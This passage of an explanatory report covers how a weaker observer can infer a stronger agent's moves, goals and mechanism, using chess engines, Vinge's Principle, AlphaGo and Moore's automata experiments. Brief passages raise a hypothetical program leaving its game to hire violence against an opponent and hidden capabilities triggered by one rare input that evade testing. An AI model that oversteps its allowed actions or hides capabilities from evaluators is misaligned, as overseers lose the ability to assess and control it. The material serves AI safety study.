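# What a less capable agent can infer about a more capable one from its behaviour

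## What is observed and what is inferred

An agent can watch a more capable one and try to infer what it will do, what it wants, what it can do and how it works. Automata theory, economics, machine learning and AI safety each study some part of this problem, mostly under different names. Here, the observer is the agent that draws the inferences, and the stronger agent is the one it watches. "Stronger" means only that it performs better in the domain under discussion.

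A club chess player might have a hundred games played by Stockfish 19, a free chess program released in September 2026. Engines like this search possible continuations and score the resulting positions. The Stockfish team's notes on the previous version describe it as stronger than any human even on old hardware, and able to search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. The player wants to know what the engine will play next, whether it will win, how it evaluates positions, how strong it is and how it got that way.

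The player can easily predict whether the engine will win. It will almost certainly beat the player, who hardly needs to see its games to know that. Against another engine, the player can only give a probability. The Stockfish team reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points for version 19 over version 18. Elo is the usual scale for chess ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected score (wins plus half the draws). For a 44-point lead, that score is about 56%.

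The next move is much harder to predict. A hundred games contain only a few thousand positions, so the positions in the middle of the next game will almost certainly be new. The player will correctly predict the forced recaptures and many of the opening moves, but will do much worse on the quiet moves.

The games show which moves the engine chose but not the scores that led to them, and even the scores would not settle how it evaluates positions. Press and Golubev (2026) point out in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* that an engine's evaluation gives its preferred move without the chess ideas behind the preference. Their own method puts such ideas into words, and they test whether the ideas carry over to new positions, but not whether they match the engine's internal reasoning.

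The engine's training history is even further removed from what an observer sees, because the moves contain no record of it. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which a strong network from another engine, Leela, had rescored.

### Policy, mechanism and kinds of data

The engine's next move depends on its policy, the complete rule for what an agent does in every situation. Stockfish's policy specifies a move for every legal position under every combination of clock setting and hardware, since both can change the move.

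How a chess engine evaluates positions is a question about its mechanism, the internal process that produces its policy. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that first defeated a world champion, combined a complex handcrafted evaluation with a search method called alpha-beta pruning. Some newer engines use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026). In version 16.1, the Stockfish team removed their engine's handcrafted evaluation and made its evaluation fully neural. That release gained up to 27 Elo points, or an expected score of about 54% against its predecessor. Someone with a hundred results from each version could easily miss the change. Different mechanisms can also produce exactly the same policy, in which case no record of moves can distinguish them.

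Reading the hundred games is passive observation, because the player sees only the positions that arose in them. The player can also query the engine by setting up a position and recording its reply. If the player suspects that the engine overvalues bishops, a query can test this directly, whereas the hundred games may contain no suitable position.

A fact is identifiable if, given stated assumptions, unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one answer. The engine's expected score against a fixed opponent is identifiable from game results, provided neither side changes, because the average score converges to it as games accumulate. The engine's training history is not identifiable from its moves, because a network with the same weights would play the same chess however those weights were produced.

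Whether a fact can be identified therefore depends on the kind of data as well as on the fact itself. Stockfish's code is open, so the player could read how the evaluation works instead of studying games. The games themselves would be no more informative than before.

### What "more capable" can mean

So far, this report has compared the observer and the stronger agent by their results, which is what ratings measure. "More capable" has at least three other senses, and an agent can be more capable in one sense but not in another.

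The more capable agent may simply have more computation. A reader commenting on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, objected that a person could in principle work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so "predict" every move. On this view the machine is faster than the human but not more competent. The calculation is possible in principle, so claims about what an observer cannot predict need a time limit. But in practice, a person checking one position a minute without sleep would need about 950 years to cover what Stockfish can search in one second.

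A less capable agent may learn more from the same data than a more capable one. The same commenter noted that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, trained on many more games than any human could play in a lifetime. A person who always loses to it may still learn more per game than it did.

One agent can also be more capable than another in the sense that it makes finer distinctions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) defines this exactly. Each agent's possible inputs fall into groups that it cannot tell apart, and agent B is at least as sharp as agent A if A confuses every pair of inputs that B confuses. Anything an agent works out from what it perceives must be the same for all the inputs in a group, so an observer's judgements can be no finer than its perception. Sharpness is necessary for competence but does not guarantee it, since a program that only copies its input back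 distinguishes every input and may understand none of them.

Mahran's ordering also leaves many pairs of agents unranked. The engine distinguishes between positions that look equivalent to the club player, but the player can see that the opponent is nervous while the engine receives only the moves, so neither is sharper than the other. Mahran expects it to be unusual for one agent to draw all of the other's distinctions and more.

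In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against putting all minds on one scale. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and an agent may do well with some and badly with others. Getting a single number requires sorting the tasks into types and weighting them, and they argue that no sorting or weighting is privileged. A system might score 3.56 under one reasonable model of intelligence and quite differently under another that is about equally reasonable.

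Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman ability with surprising blunders, sometimes within one domain. One of their examples is the adversarial image, a picture that a classifier gets wrong after a change too slight for people to see. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features of the images that humans cannot see. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Neither one absurd failure nor a high IQ score shows how capable a system is overall.

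If abilities are strongly correlated, almost any weighting gives nearly the same ranking, and a single number loses little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the correlations are weak, drawing on animal cognition and on the psychologist Howard Gardner's work on human abilities. This evidence is suggestive for AI systems but does not measure them directly. Even if the correlations are weak, an agent that does better at every task ranks higher under every weighting. A superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, is therefore a coherent idea on their view, though they think an uneven profile of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely.

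A club player studying Stockfish's games is weaker than Stockfish at chess but better at nearly everything else, and can use some of those other abilities to understand the games, for instance by reading the release notes.

### Three reasons an inference can fail

Suppose the player studies the games for a month and gets an answer wrong, or gets none. There may have been too few observations, the player may have been too weak an observer to use them, or the data may have been compatible with several answers, so that no observer could have chosen between them on that evidence. These problems call for different remedies, but writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them. For example, *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026) defines non-identifiability as what happens when several models remain compatible with the same observations "under finite data, partial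 observability, and representational constraints". That fairly describes the situation of people arguing over the same documents, which is the paper's subject, but they cannot use the definition to decide whether to collect more documents, think harder or look for another kind of evidence.

A less capable agent may have too few observations to measure a more capable one's ability precisely, as chess engine ratings show. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports results from a group that plays engines against one another. On its list for Fischer Random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, an engine with 463 games has an error margin of 21 Elo points either way, and one with 15,069 games has a margin of 5. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the number of games, so a hundred games on that list would leave a margin of about 45 points,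 as large as the reported improvement from Stockfish 18 to Stockfish 19. A hundred games are therefore plenty to establish that an engine is very strong, but may be too few to tell which version played them.

Small samples can also make explanations unreliable. Press and Golubev showed language models four positions in which a player had kept an advantage and four that followed a weaker move, and asked for a rule to distinguish them. One model, Anthropic's Fable 5, proposed a rule that checked for White's queen on one particular square and Black's on another. The rule fitted all eight examples, but it scored zero because it also held in every "nearby negative", a position very like the good ones except that a later weak move had thrown away the advantage. When Press and Golubev had the models propose rules and test them against 200,000 positions, Fable 5's average score rose from 3.1% to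 29.6%. The procedure changed along with the amount of data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the data alone.

Sometimes the data contain the answer, but the observer is too weak to extract it. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences of moves engines recommend often exceed the cognitive limits of most players. Seeing more games of the same sort would not help such a player.

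One measure of how much pattern an object contains is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost always have a complexity close to a million bits. The measure ignores how long the program takes to run and how hard it is to find, but a real observer can't ignore either. Cryptographers rely on this when they use short programs to stretch a secret key into a long stream of bits. The stream has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it looks like noise to anyone who has neither the key nor the time to search for it.

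*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines structure and randomness relative to an observer's computational limits. For an observer with a bound T on running time, it takes the program that compresses the data best, on average, within that bound. The compressed description consists of the bits that state the program and the bits that then encode the data with its help. The length of the first part is the epiplexity, S_T, which measures the structure visible at that level of computation. The length of the second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures whatever still looks random. The division between the two depends on T, so a manoeuvre by Stockfish that belongs in H_T for a club player may belong in S_T for a grandmaster watching the same game.

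Some data fit several answers for any observer, even one with no computational limits. The standard ideal of such an observer is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. It starts with every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight (in the usual version, a program n bits long gets weight 2^−n) and updates on the data. After a long run of 010101, it assigns a high probability to the alternation continuing and keeps a little weight on every program that produces the same run and then breaks the pattern.

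Now let two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ give the same probability to every record of play D that could ever turn up. They might be two accounts of where the same set of network weights came from. By Bayes' rule,

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

If two hypotheses predict the same moves, even a billion games won't change the odds between them. An ideal learner will still favour the shorter hypothesis, but it did so before seeing any games. An observer can tell the two apart only by adding an assumption or finding a different kind of data. Takahashi recommends looking for an observation or an intervention on which rival models' predictions differ by more than some threshold. If the models disagree about positions that never arose in the archive, the observer can query the agent about one of those positions. If they agree about every possible position, the observer needs evidence other than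 moves.

An observer may not know whether it has too little data or too little ability. A player may find the engine's sacrifice strange because they have seen too few like it, or because they cannot calculate far enough to see the point. One check is to show the same games to a stronger player. If that player can explain the move, the data were sufficient. If the stronger player is puzzled too, the observer can conclude little.

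### Where the question came from

Much of the discussion of predicting smarter minds goes back to Vernor Vinge's trouble with a plot. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls that in 1962, as a high school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link from mind to computer. His younger sister found the plot dull, except for the part about the chimpanzee on which the experimenters first tried the device. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and sold it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. He planned to write the "important" story, with the human hero, later.

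Vinge once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. By his account, reproduced in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or deal with them as children or in disguise. He also drew a broader conclusion about the future. His essay *Technological Singularity* describes science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future", and in a 2003 interview with Blaschke, *Vernor Vinge*, he said that the world after the creation of superhuman minds is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

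Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned the literary lesson into a rule that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Vinge's Principle, the version for real agents, is that a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. The argument is that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

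These claims differ greatly in strength. Campbell's was about portraying a superior mind from the inside, which is closest to a question about mechanism. Vinge's Principle is only about getting the policy exactly right. Vinge's own remark to Blaschke covers a whole future world, and neither of the others implies it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* expressly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Its title is the term for being unsure of such an agent's moves but fairly sure of where they will lead.

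## Predicting the result without predicting the moves

The argument for Vinge's Principle is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a club player could name Deep Blue's move in any position, unaided and within a game's time limit. The player could then play those moves against a grandmaster and score as well as Deep Blue. Since the player is much weaker than Deep Blue, they must predict the wrong move in some positions.

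The argument does not show how many such positions there are. A player who predicted 95% of Deep Blue's moves and went badly wrong on the rest might still lose most games. The argument also applies to Deep Blue's programmers. Arbital points out that they gave up the ability to foresee its moves by writing a program that played better than they did. They still knew how it chose among moves and that it would try to win.

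### What a belief about skill predicts

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, play a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky, a weak player, would guess either man's next move by looking for the best move he could find, so in any given position his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change his forecast of any single move. It only raises the probability he gives to Kasparov winning. This is a real prediction because Kasparov could lose.

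His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn, and he does not even need to know where the drive began, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. His confidence depends on the friend wanting him to catch the flight, being able to plan a route and knowing the city well enough. If the friend secretly wants him to miss the flight, greater skill at driving and planning makes his forecast more likely to be wrong.

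### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A forecast of the result need not be built up from forecasts of the moves. Arbital argues for this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, and Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* gives an earlier version with Kasparov in its place. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue is a player that picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. If the observer gives 60% to a recapture, 38% to a quiet developing move and 2% to a queen sacrifice, RandomBlue will sacrifice its queen 2% of the time. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore the same whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing.

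The observer nevertheless expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue's only chess knowledge is the observer's, and it uses it less well, because the observer would always play the move that looked best and RandomBlue plays it only some of the time. If each of RandomBlue's moves has a 5% chance of being a serious blunder, it will get through forty moves without one only about 13% of the time.

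Suppose Deep Blue now plays the queen sacrifice, z. It chooses the move with the highest expected value by its own estimate, so EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y. The observer had thought some of those other moves were much better than z. They may all be worse than they looked, but it is more likely that z is better than it looked, so the observer should expect to do worse in the rest of the game. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it has randomly picked one that the observer had good reason to rate low, and the observer should expect to win sooner.

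RandomBlue can make dreadful moves that Deep Blue would not, even if the observer's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that moves given 2% occur about 2% of the time. Some readers of Yudkowsky's version suspected a trick here, but calibration is a weak requirement. An observer who gives each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37 is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one of them will be played, and a RandomBlue built on those probabilities would choose uniformly at random. Over many games, Deep Blue and RandomBlue play moves the observer gave 2% equally often, but Deep Blue plays the ones that have a justification the observer missed, while RandomBlue plays any of them.

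An observer with unlimited computing power could not hold both forecasts at once. As long as each forecast takes account of the moves already played, the probability of a complete game is a product:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

Adding up these products for every game that White wins gives the probability that White wins. Deep Blue and RandomBlue have the same factors at every step, so they must have the same total. An observer who did the sum and was still sure that Deep Blue would win would hold contradictory beliefs, and would have to shift probability in the lists towards moves that lead to wins. No real observer can do the sum, because there are far too many possible games. The observer believes that Deep Blue will win because of its record and its purpose, and cannot fully work that belief into the forecasts of particular moves.

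Another reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* blamed RandomBlue's weakness on its lack of a plan, since it might start building in one direction and then sample a move that suits another. Someone replied that most chess engines carry no plan from one move to the next and still compete with the best players.

### When the moves are predictable

A stronger player's moves are sometimes easy to predict. In tic-tac-toe, anyone who has learned the basic strategy can play perfectly, so no opponent can be unpredictable because of greater skill. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that this holds only while players are limited to marking the grid. A program would have other options if it could turn its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

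The argument also doesn't apply where greater ability doesn't improve the result. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. A problem is not rich if it has a single solution that nobody can reach and every other option is equally useless. A much more capable agent may do no better on such a problem than a person.

An observer who has the program and enough time can predict its moves by running it, provided that it behaves the same way each time. This is hopeless by hand but easy with a computer. It does not contradict the argument, because the limit applies to a player without the engine. A club player who had the engine could also win games by copying its moves.

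Novelists use extra time in the same way to get around Vinge's rule that characters cannot be much smarter than their authors. Arbital cites the science-fiction writer Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Authors can also choose only puzzles the character can solve, plant the necessary resources in earlier chapters, or decree that a good-sounding idea works. Niven still found superhumanly intelligent characters very hard to write, because extra time makes up for a difference in speed much better than for a difference in the quality of ideas.

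### How often predictors match the moves

A stronger player may also choose mostly obvious moves. Chess researchers measure this with move matching, which *Chess Performance Benchmarking* defines as the fraction of a player's moves that agree with an engine's choice. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to estimate how Stockfish 16 would score each legal move, then had them play the move with the highest estimate. The networks did no search of their own. The largest had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

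| Player | Matches Stockfish 16's choice | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 64.2% | 2007 |
| 136 million parameters | 68.5% | 2224 |
| 270 million parameters | 69.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16 | 100% | 2706 |

The training positions had about 29 legal moves on average, so random guessing would match Stockfish's move only a few percent of the time. The largest network agreed with Stockfish on more than two moves in three, but it was rated 407 Elo points lower, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish. If its matches were independent, it would match forty moves in a row about once in two million attempts. About 15% of the test positions had also appeared in the training data, most of them from early in the game, so the agreement rate for new positions may be somewhat lower.

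A mismatch is not always a mistake, since a position may have several equally good moves. But a series of individually good moves can fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues noticed that in overwhelmingly winning positions their networks gave several moves nearly the same top score, switched between ways of winning, and sometimes drew or even lost. In one game, the smallest network passed over a checkmate in three moves for one in five, with no guarantee that it would complete it. This supports the reader who thought that RandomBlue would play worse because it samples each move separately, at least for a player that does not search ahead.

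The kind of data also mattered. In a smaller experiment, a network trained only on Stockfish's chosen moves chose the same move as Stockfish 56.7% of the time, and one trained on Stockfish's scores for every legal move did so 63.0% of the time. The scores supplied about thirty times as much data from the same games. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both networks the same number of data points, the one trained on moves alone was still about 250 Elo points weaker. An observer who sees only the moves doesn't learn how the engine scored the alternatives.

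Human moves are harder to match. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a network trained on fast games from the website Lichess and given the players' ratings. It correctly predicted 57.1% of the moves in its test set, which left out the first ten moves of each game and moves made in time trouble. The previous best was 55.9%, from a model more than four times as large that also used search.

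*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports that its network predicted 55% of expert moves in professional games, about as many as a human player ranked 6 dan. The human result is the closest comparison to the club player's situation, because a strong player tried to guess the moves of still stronger ones and got a little over half of them right. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) reports that accuracy was highest in the opening and near the end of the game and lowest in the complicated middle. Occasionally the expert's move was not among the forty that the network rated most likely.

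Being stronger than a player is also not enough to predict that player's moves. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), no version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% of human moves at any level of skill tested. Maia, which was trained to predict human moves instead of good ones, reached 52%. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Expected Creative Surprises* that predicting Kasparov exactly would require modelling his limitations and errors too, which would turn the task into psychology. Shane Legg's theorem on prediction concerns how complex a predictor must be, not how well it plays.

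### Move 37

The best-known surprising move by a stronger program is AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go professionals, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Aja Huang, from the 2014 Go study, placed the stones for the program. AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Professionals usually avoided such moves because they let the opponent build solid territory along the side.

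Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating in English, could not tell whether move 37 was good or bad, and his co-host Chris Garlock took it for a mistake. Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, said it was "not a human move" and came to find it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, 4–1. We cannot tell from the win alone how much move 37 contributed, since AlphaGo also won three other games.

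One of AlphaGo's networks, which DeepMind had trained to predict the moves of strong human players, gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo used such predictions only as a starting point for its search, so an observer who treated the figure as a forecast of AlphaGo's own play would have been far too confident that AlphaGo would not play the move.

In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 was also a surprise, and AlphaGo's network had again given it a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made a mistake in reply at move 79, but that its estimate of its chances did not fall until about move 87. The commentators thought several of AlphaGo's next moves were blunders, and they were right. AlphaGo lost the game. A surprising move by a stronger player is a good sign for that player on average, but an observer needs assumptions about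 how the player goes wrong to tell whether a particular move is an insight or a mistake.

### Unpredictable without being stronger

Weak players are hard to predict too. Monroe and colleagues found that the accuracy of their predictions levelled off at around 50% for low-rated players, however large the network. They attribute some of the uncertainty to inconsistency, since a weak player may choose differently in the same position on another day, and the rest to the limits of the predictor. In their account, strong players are more consistent but take a more sophisticated model to predict. As this would suggest, enlarging the network helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones. Giving it the previous seven positions helped most with weak players, probably because their earlier moves revealed something about them. This explanation is an interpretation of the patterns,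 since nobody had the same players repeat the same positions.

A low match rate does not show that an agent is strong. Arbital uses the term "cognitive uncontainability" for cases where an observer cannot imagine or search all of an agent's options. Greater intelligence is one cause, but Arbital also describes a program that is less competent than people overall but searches a part of the space of options that they find hard to explore. Most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things fit this description. A program that exploits a bug in a video game may surprise its programmers without being able to beat them at the game played as intended.

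In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house could have understood a plan to run river water over its surfaces. The same person would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because the sketch makes sense only to someone who knows the relevant physics. The observer then can't pick out the right plan even from a list that includes it. The result is also harder to predict. Someone who trusted the inventor might have predicted a cooler house, but could not have said how cool, and Arbital notes that in such cases an observer cannot easily set a low upper limit on what the agent might achieve.

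### When the goal is unknown

So far the observer has known the stronger agent's goal. Deep Blue was built to win, and the friend wants to reach the airport. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If it contains metal pipes, an observer can guess that the builders needed a stable shape and chose a hard material to keep it. If it contains superconducting cables, the builders probably wanted to carry electrical energy without wasting it. The observer can conclude that the builders were highly intelligent without knowing what the machine does.

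Very different goals often call for the same intermediate steps, an idea known in AI safety as instrumental convergence. An observer may therefore be more certain of an agent's methods than of its goals. If one short description fits the results of the agent's past actions, the observer can also guess that the agent was aiming for results of that kind and expect more of them, even if it can't predict the agent's next action.

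The inference depends on the observer's knowledge of engineering. A person from the 11th century would see nothing clever in a superconducting cable, so an observer might be most likely to overlook the most advanced parts of an alien machine. Good design also doesn't prove that there was a designer. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as another process whose results are easier to predict than its steps, and an eye or a wing would pass the same test as the pipes.

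### Agency as predictable results

Some researchers in the theory of agency use this pattern to explain what an agent is. They call their account "Vingean agency" and illustrate it with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, and he expects her to achieve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of would. He can't predict her actions, so he understands her mainly through what she wants. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. He has little need to track her beliefs separately, because on average his best estimate of them is the same as his own beliefs.

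On this account, agency depends on who is looking. If Bob learns enough to calculate Alice's every move, she stops being an agent to him in the Vingean sense, although nothing about her has changed. A person who knows how ants follow trails sees little agency in them, but can still save effort by thinking of them as creatures that find food. The proposal is that all agency may be Vingean from some point of view. Standard theorems that represent an agent's choices by probabilities and utilities leave out Vingean agency because they start from a complete list of the agent's choices.

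One critic didn't mind that the concept of agency becomes unnecessary to an observer who can compute the details, since the same is true of every abstraction. The critic argued that the concept of density is still sound even though someone with enough resources could predict a helium balloon's rise from the motion of each molecule. The proposer accepted the comparison but wanted to know how agency relates to other ideas about optimisation, and thought that trying to understand agency without the observer's uncertainty was like trying to understand entropy without uncertainty.

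Another critic disputed the claim that Bob needs no separate record of Alice's beliefs. Suppose Alice has just invented general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. He knows that she thinks space and time are relative, but he can't use her theory, so he has to make his own predictions with Newton's physics. The proposer replied that Bob can accept her statement as true without understanding it, but conceded that he might need a special model for the strange mathematics she writes on the whiteboard. Bob may also have seen evidence that Alice has not. However intelligent she is, she may be unable to work out facts that he looked up, and he will predict her better if he keeps track of what she doesn't know.

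Simple machines are a further difficulty for the definition. Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* had already pointed out that nobody can predict a pinball's path, though everybody knows it will end in the hole at the bottom. One reply was that the pinball is like RandomBlue, because an observer given the probabilities for each bounce can derive where it will finish without referring to a goal, but cannot tell from their probabilities for Kasparov's moves that he will win. This reply works for an observer who can do the derivation for the pinball but not for chess, so it too depends on the observer's computing power.

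The thermostat is harder to dismiss. Set to 20°C, it will keep a room near that temperature, but an observer who doesn't know the weather or the number of visitors can't predict when the heating will come on. The reader who raised this example argued that there is nothing mysterious about Kasparov or the airport drive either, because all control systems choose their actions to produce a result. If so, results that are more predictable than actions are a sign of control, which may take very little intelligence. One participant in the discussion of Vingean agency raised the separate problem of whether behaviour like an agent's implies an internal structure like an agent's, which predictable results also leave open.

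## Reconstructing a hidden machine from its inputs and outputs

Automata theorists, who study abstract machines, have long asked whether a machine's behaviour reveals its internal structure. Edward F. Moore took up the question in a 1956 paper, "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" ("Gedanken-experiment" means thought experiment). He imagined a machine in a sealed box. It has a finite number of internal states, each with a fixed output, and each input moves it to a next state that depends only on that input and the present state. The observer can only choose the inputs and read the outputs.

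A hidden machine can be very hard to work out from outside even if it has only a couple of dozen states and isn't better than the observer at anything.

### Moore's experiments

One of Moore's own examples has four states, called A to D here, and two possible inputs.

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
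| D | 1 | B | B |

If the machine starts in A and receives 0, 0, 1, it moves to D, then B, then C. The observer reads 0, 1, 0, 0, including the output before the first input.

Suppose someone adds a fifth state, E, with the same output and the same next states as B, and rewires D so that input 1 leads to E. No observer could distinguish the new machine from the old one by its inputs and outputs, because B and E respond identically to every sequence of inputs.

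Machines with the same behaviour can differ by much more than a redundant state. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example of two machines with ten states each and a single input symbol. Each can reproduce every output sequence of the other, but neither machine's states can be matched to states of the other so that both the outputs and the moves between states correspond.

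Moore's second result concerns observers who don't know how many states the machine might have. Suppose an observer has tried 1,000 inputs on the four-state machine and every output agreed with the table. A different machine, with about 4,000 states, could count its inputs, follow the table for the first 1,000 and output 0 forever after. The experiment can't rule this machine out. A longer experiment could, but it wouldn't rule out a similar machine with a longer count, so the observer has too little data after any finite experiment. If the hidden machine can be reset and every input string is tried at some point, an observer who always guesses the smallest machine that fits the data will eventually reach one with the right behaviour, but will never be able to tell that this has happened.

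The third result is that an observer who has the full table and one copy of the four-state machine may be unable to find out which state it started in. This is true even though any two of its states are distinguishable, meaning that some input sequence produces different outputs from them. If the first output is 1, the machine started in D. If it is 0, the machine started in A, B or C, and the observer has to choose an input. Input 0 sends both A and C to D, after which no further input can show which of them it was. Input 1 likewise makes A and B indistinguishable by sending both to C. Each input destroys information that the other could have revealed, which is why some physicists have used Moore's machine as a simple model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

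An observer therefore needs two copies of the machine in the same starting state to identify that state. The observer gives 0 to one copy and 1 to the other. The replies, in that order, are 1 and 0 if the copies started in A, 0 and 0 if they started in B, and 1 and 1 if they started in C.

Finding the machine's *present* state is easier. If the first output is 0, a single input of 0 is enough. The machine is then in state D if the next output is 1, and in state A if the next output is 0.

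Moore also worked out how long such experiments need to be. *Automata & Sequential Machines, A Survey* (Chang, 1963) restates his bounds for a machine with n states, all distinguishable from one another. The length of an experiment is the number of outputs the observer reads, including the first. Length n − 1 is enough to distinguish any two states of the machine. Length 2n − 1 is enough to distinguish a state of one n-state machine from a state of another, if their behaviour differs at all. Neither limit can be lowered in general. Length n(n − 1)/2 is enough to learn which state the machine is in at the end of the experiment. Moore left open whether this last limit could be lowered. In 1957 Anatoly Karatsuba, a student in Moscow, lowered it to (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 + 1 and proved that no smaller limit holds for every machine. For four states, that reduces the limit from 6 to 4.

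Chang reports a surprising result by T. N. Hibbard that, in the worst case, finding a machine's final state takes an equally long experiment whether the observer picks each input after seeing the last output or fixes the whole sequence in advance.

The 2n − 1 bound shows how much it helps to know a limit on the number of states. Suppose the observer can reset the machine to the same starting state and knows that it has at most four states. If two such machines behave differently, some string of six inputs will reveal the difference within seven outputs. There are 64 strings of six binary inputs, so an observer who tries them all has determined how the machine will respond to an input string of any length. With a limit of 22 states, the same method takes 2⁴² strings, about 4.4 trillion.

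Any chess engine on a real computer has a limit of this sort, but the limit is too large for any observer to use. One gigabyte of memory can be in at most 2^8,000,000,000 states.

### The combination lock

For some machines, no method is better than exhaustive testing. One example is a lock that outputs 1 for a single string of 20 binary digits and 0 for everything else. The observer enters 20 digits, reads the output, resets the lock and tries again. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings, so finding the right one may take that many trials, though on average it takes about half as many.

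A lock with a 20-digit binary combination needs 22 states, with 21 to record how many correct digits it has received, from none to 20, and one to record an error. Adding 20 digits to the combination adds only 20 states but multiplies the number of combinations by about a million. At one trial per second, trying every 20-digit combination would take 12 days, while trying every 40-digit one would take about 35,000 years.

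Each failure rules out only one combination, so cleverness doesn't help. Even an observer with unlimited computing power would need just as many trials, because the only obstacle is a lack of data. If the lock instead opens whenever the *last* 20 digits entered are correct, the observer can enter one long string that contains every combination, each overlapping the next. The shortest such string has 1,048,595 digits, compared with almost 21 million for separate trials.

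An observer who gave up after 10,000 different combinations would have had less than a 1% chance of opening the lock. They might reasonably conclude that the machine always outputs 0, and they would be right about all but one of the million or so strings. That conclusion predicts the machine's outputs very well, but it misses the part of the mechanism that recognises the correct combination. Testers looking for a hidden capability in an AI system have the same problem if a single unlikely input triggers it.

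### Learning with a teacher

In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm, L*, that identifies any finite machine of this kind without trying every string. It requires two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner picks a string and finds out whether the machine accepts it, meaning that the output after the last symbol is 1. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a "teacher" either confirms that it behaves correctly on every string or supplies a counterexample, a string on which it is wrong. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares these two kinds of query with several others.

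The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through a small example. The hidden machine reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

The learner first checks the empty string, a and b. The machine rejects all three, so the learner proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything, and the teacher returns the counterexample bbb. The proposal treats having read b as the same state as having read nothing. But the machine accepts bbb and rejects bb, so reading bb after b gives a different result from reading bb at the start. The machine must therefore be in a different state after reading b than it was at the start.

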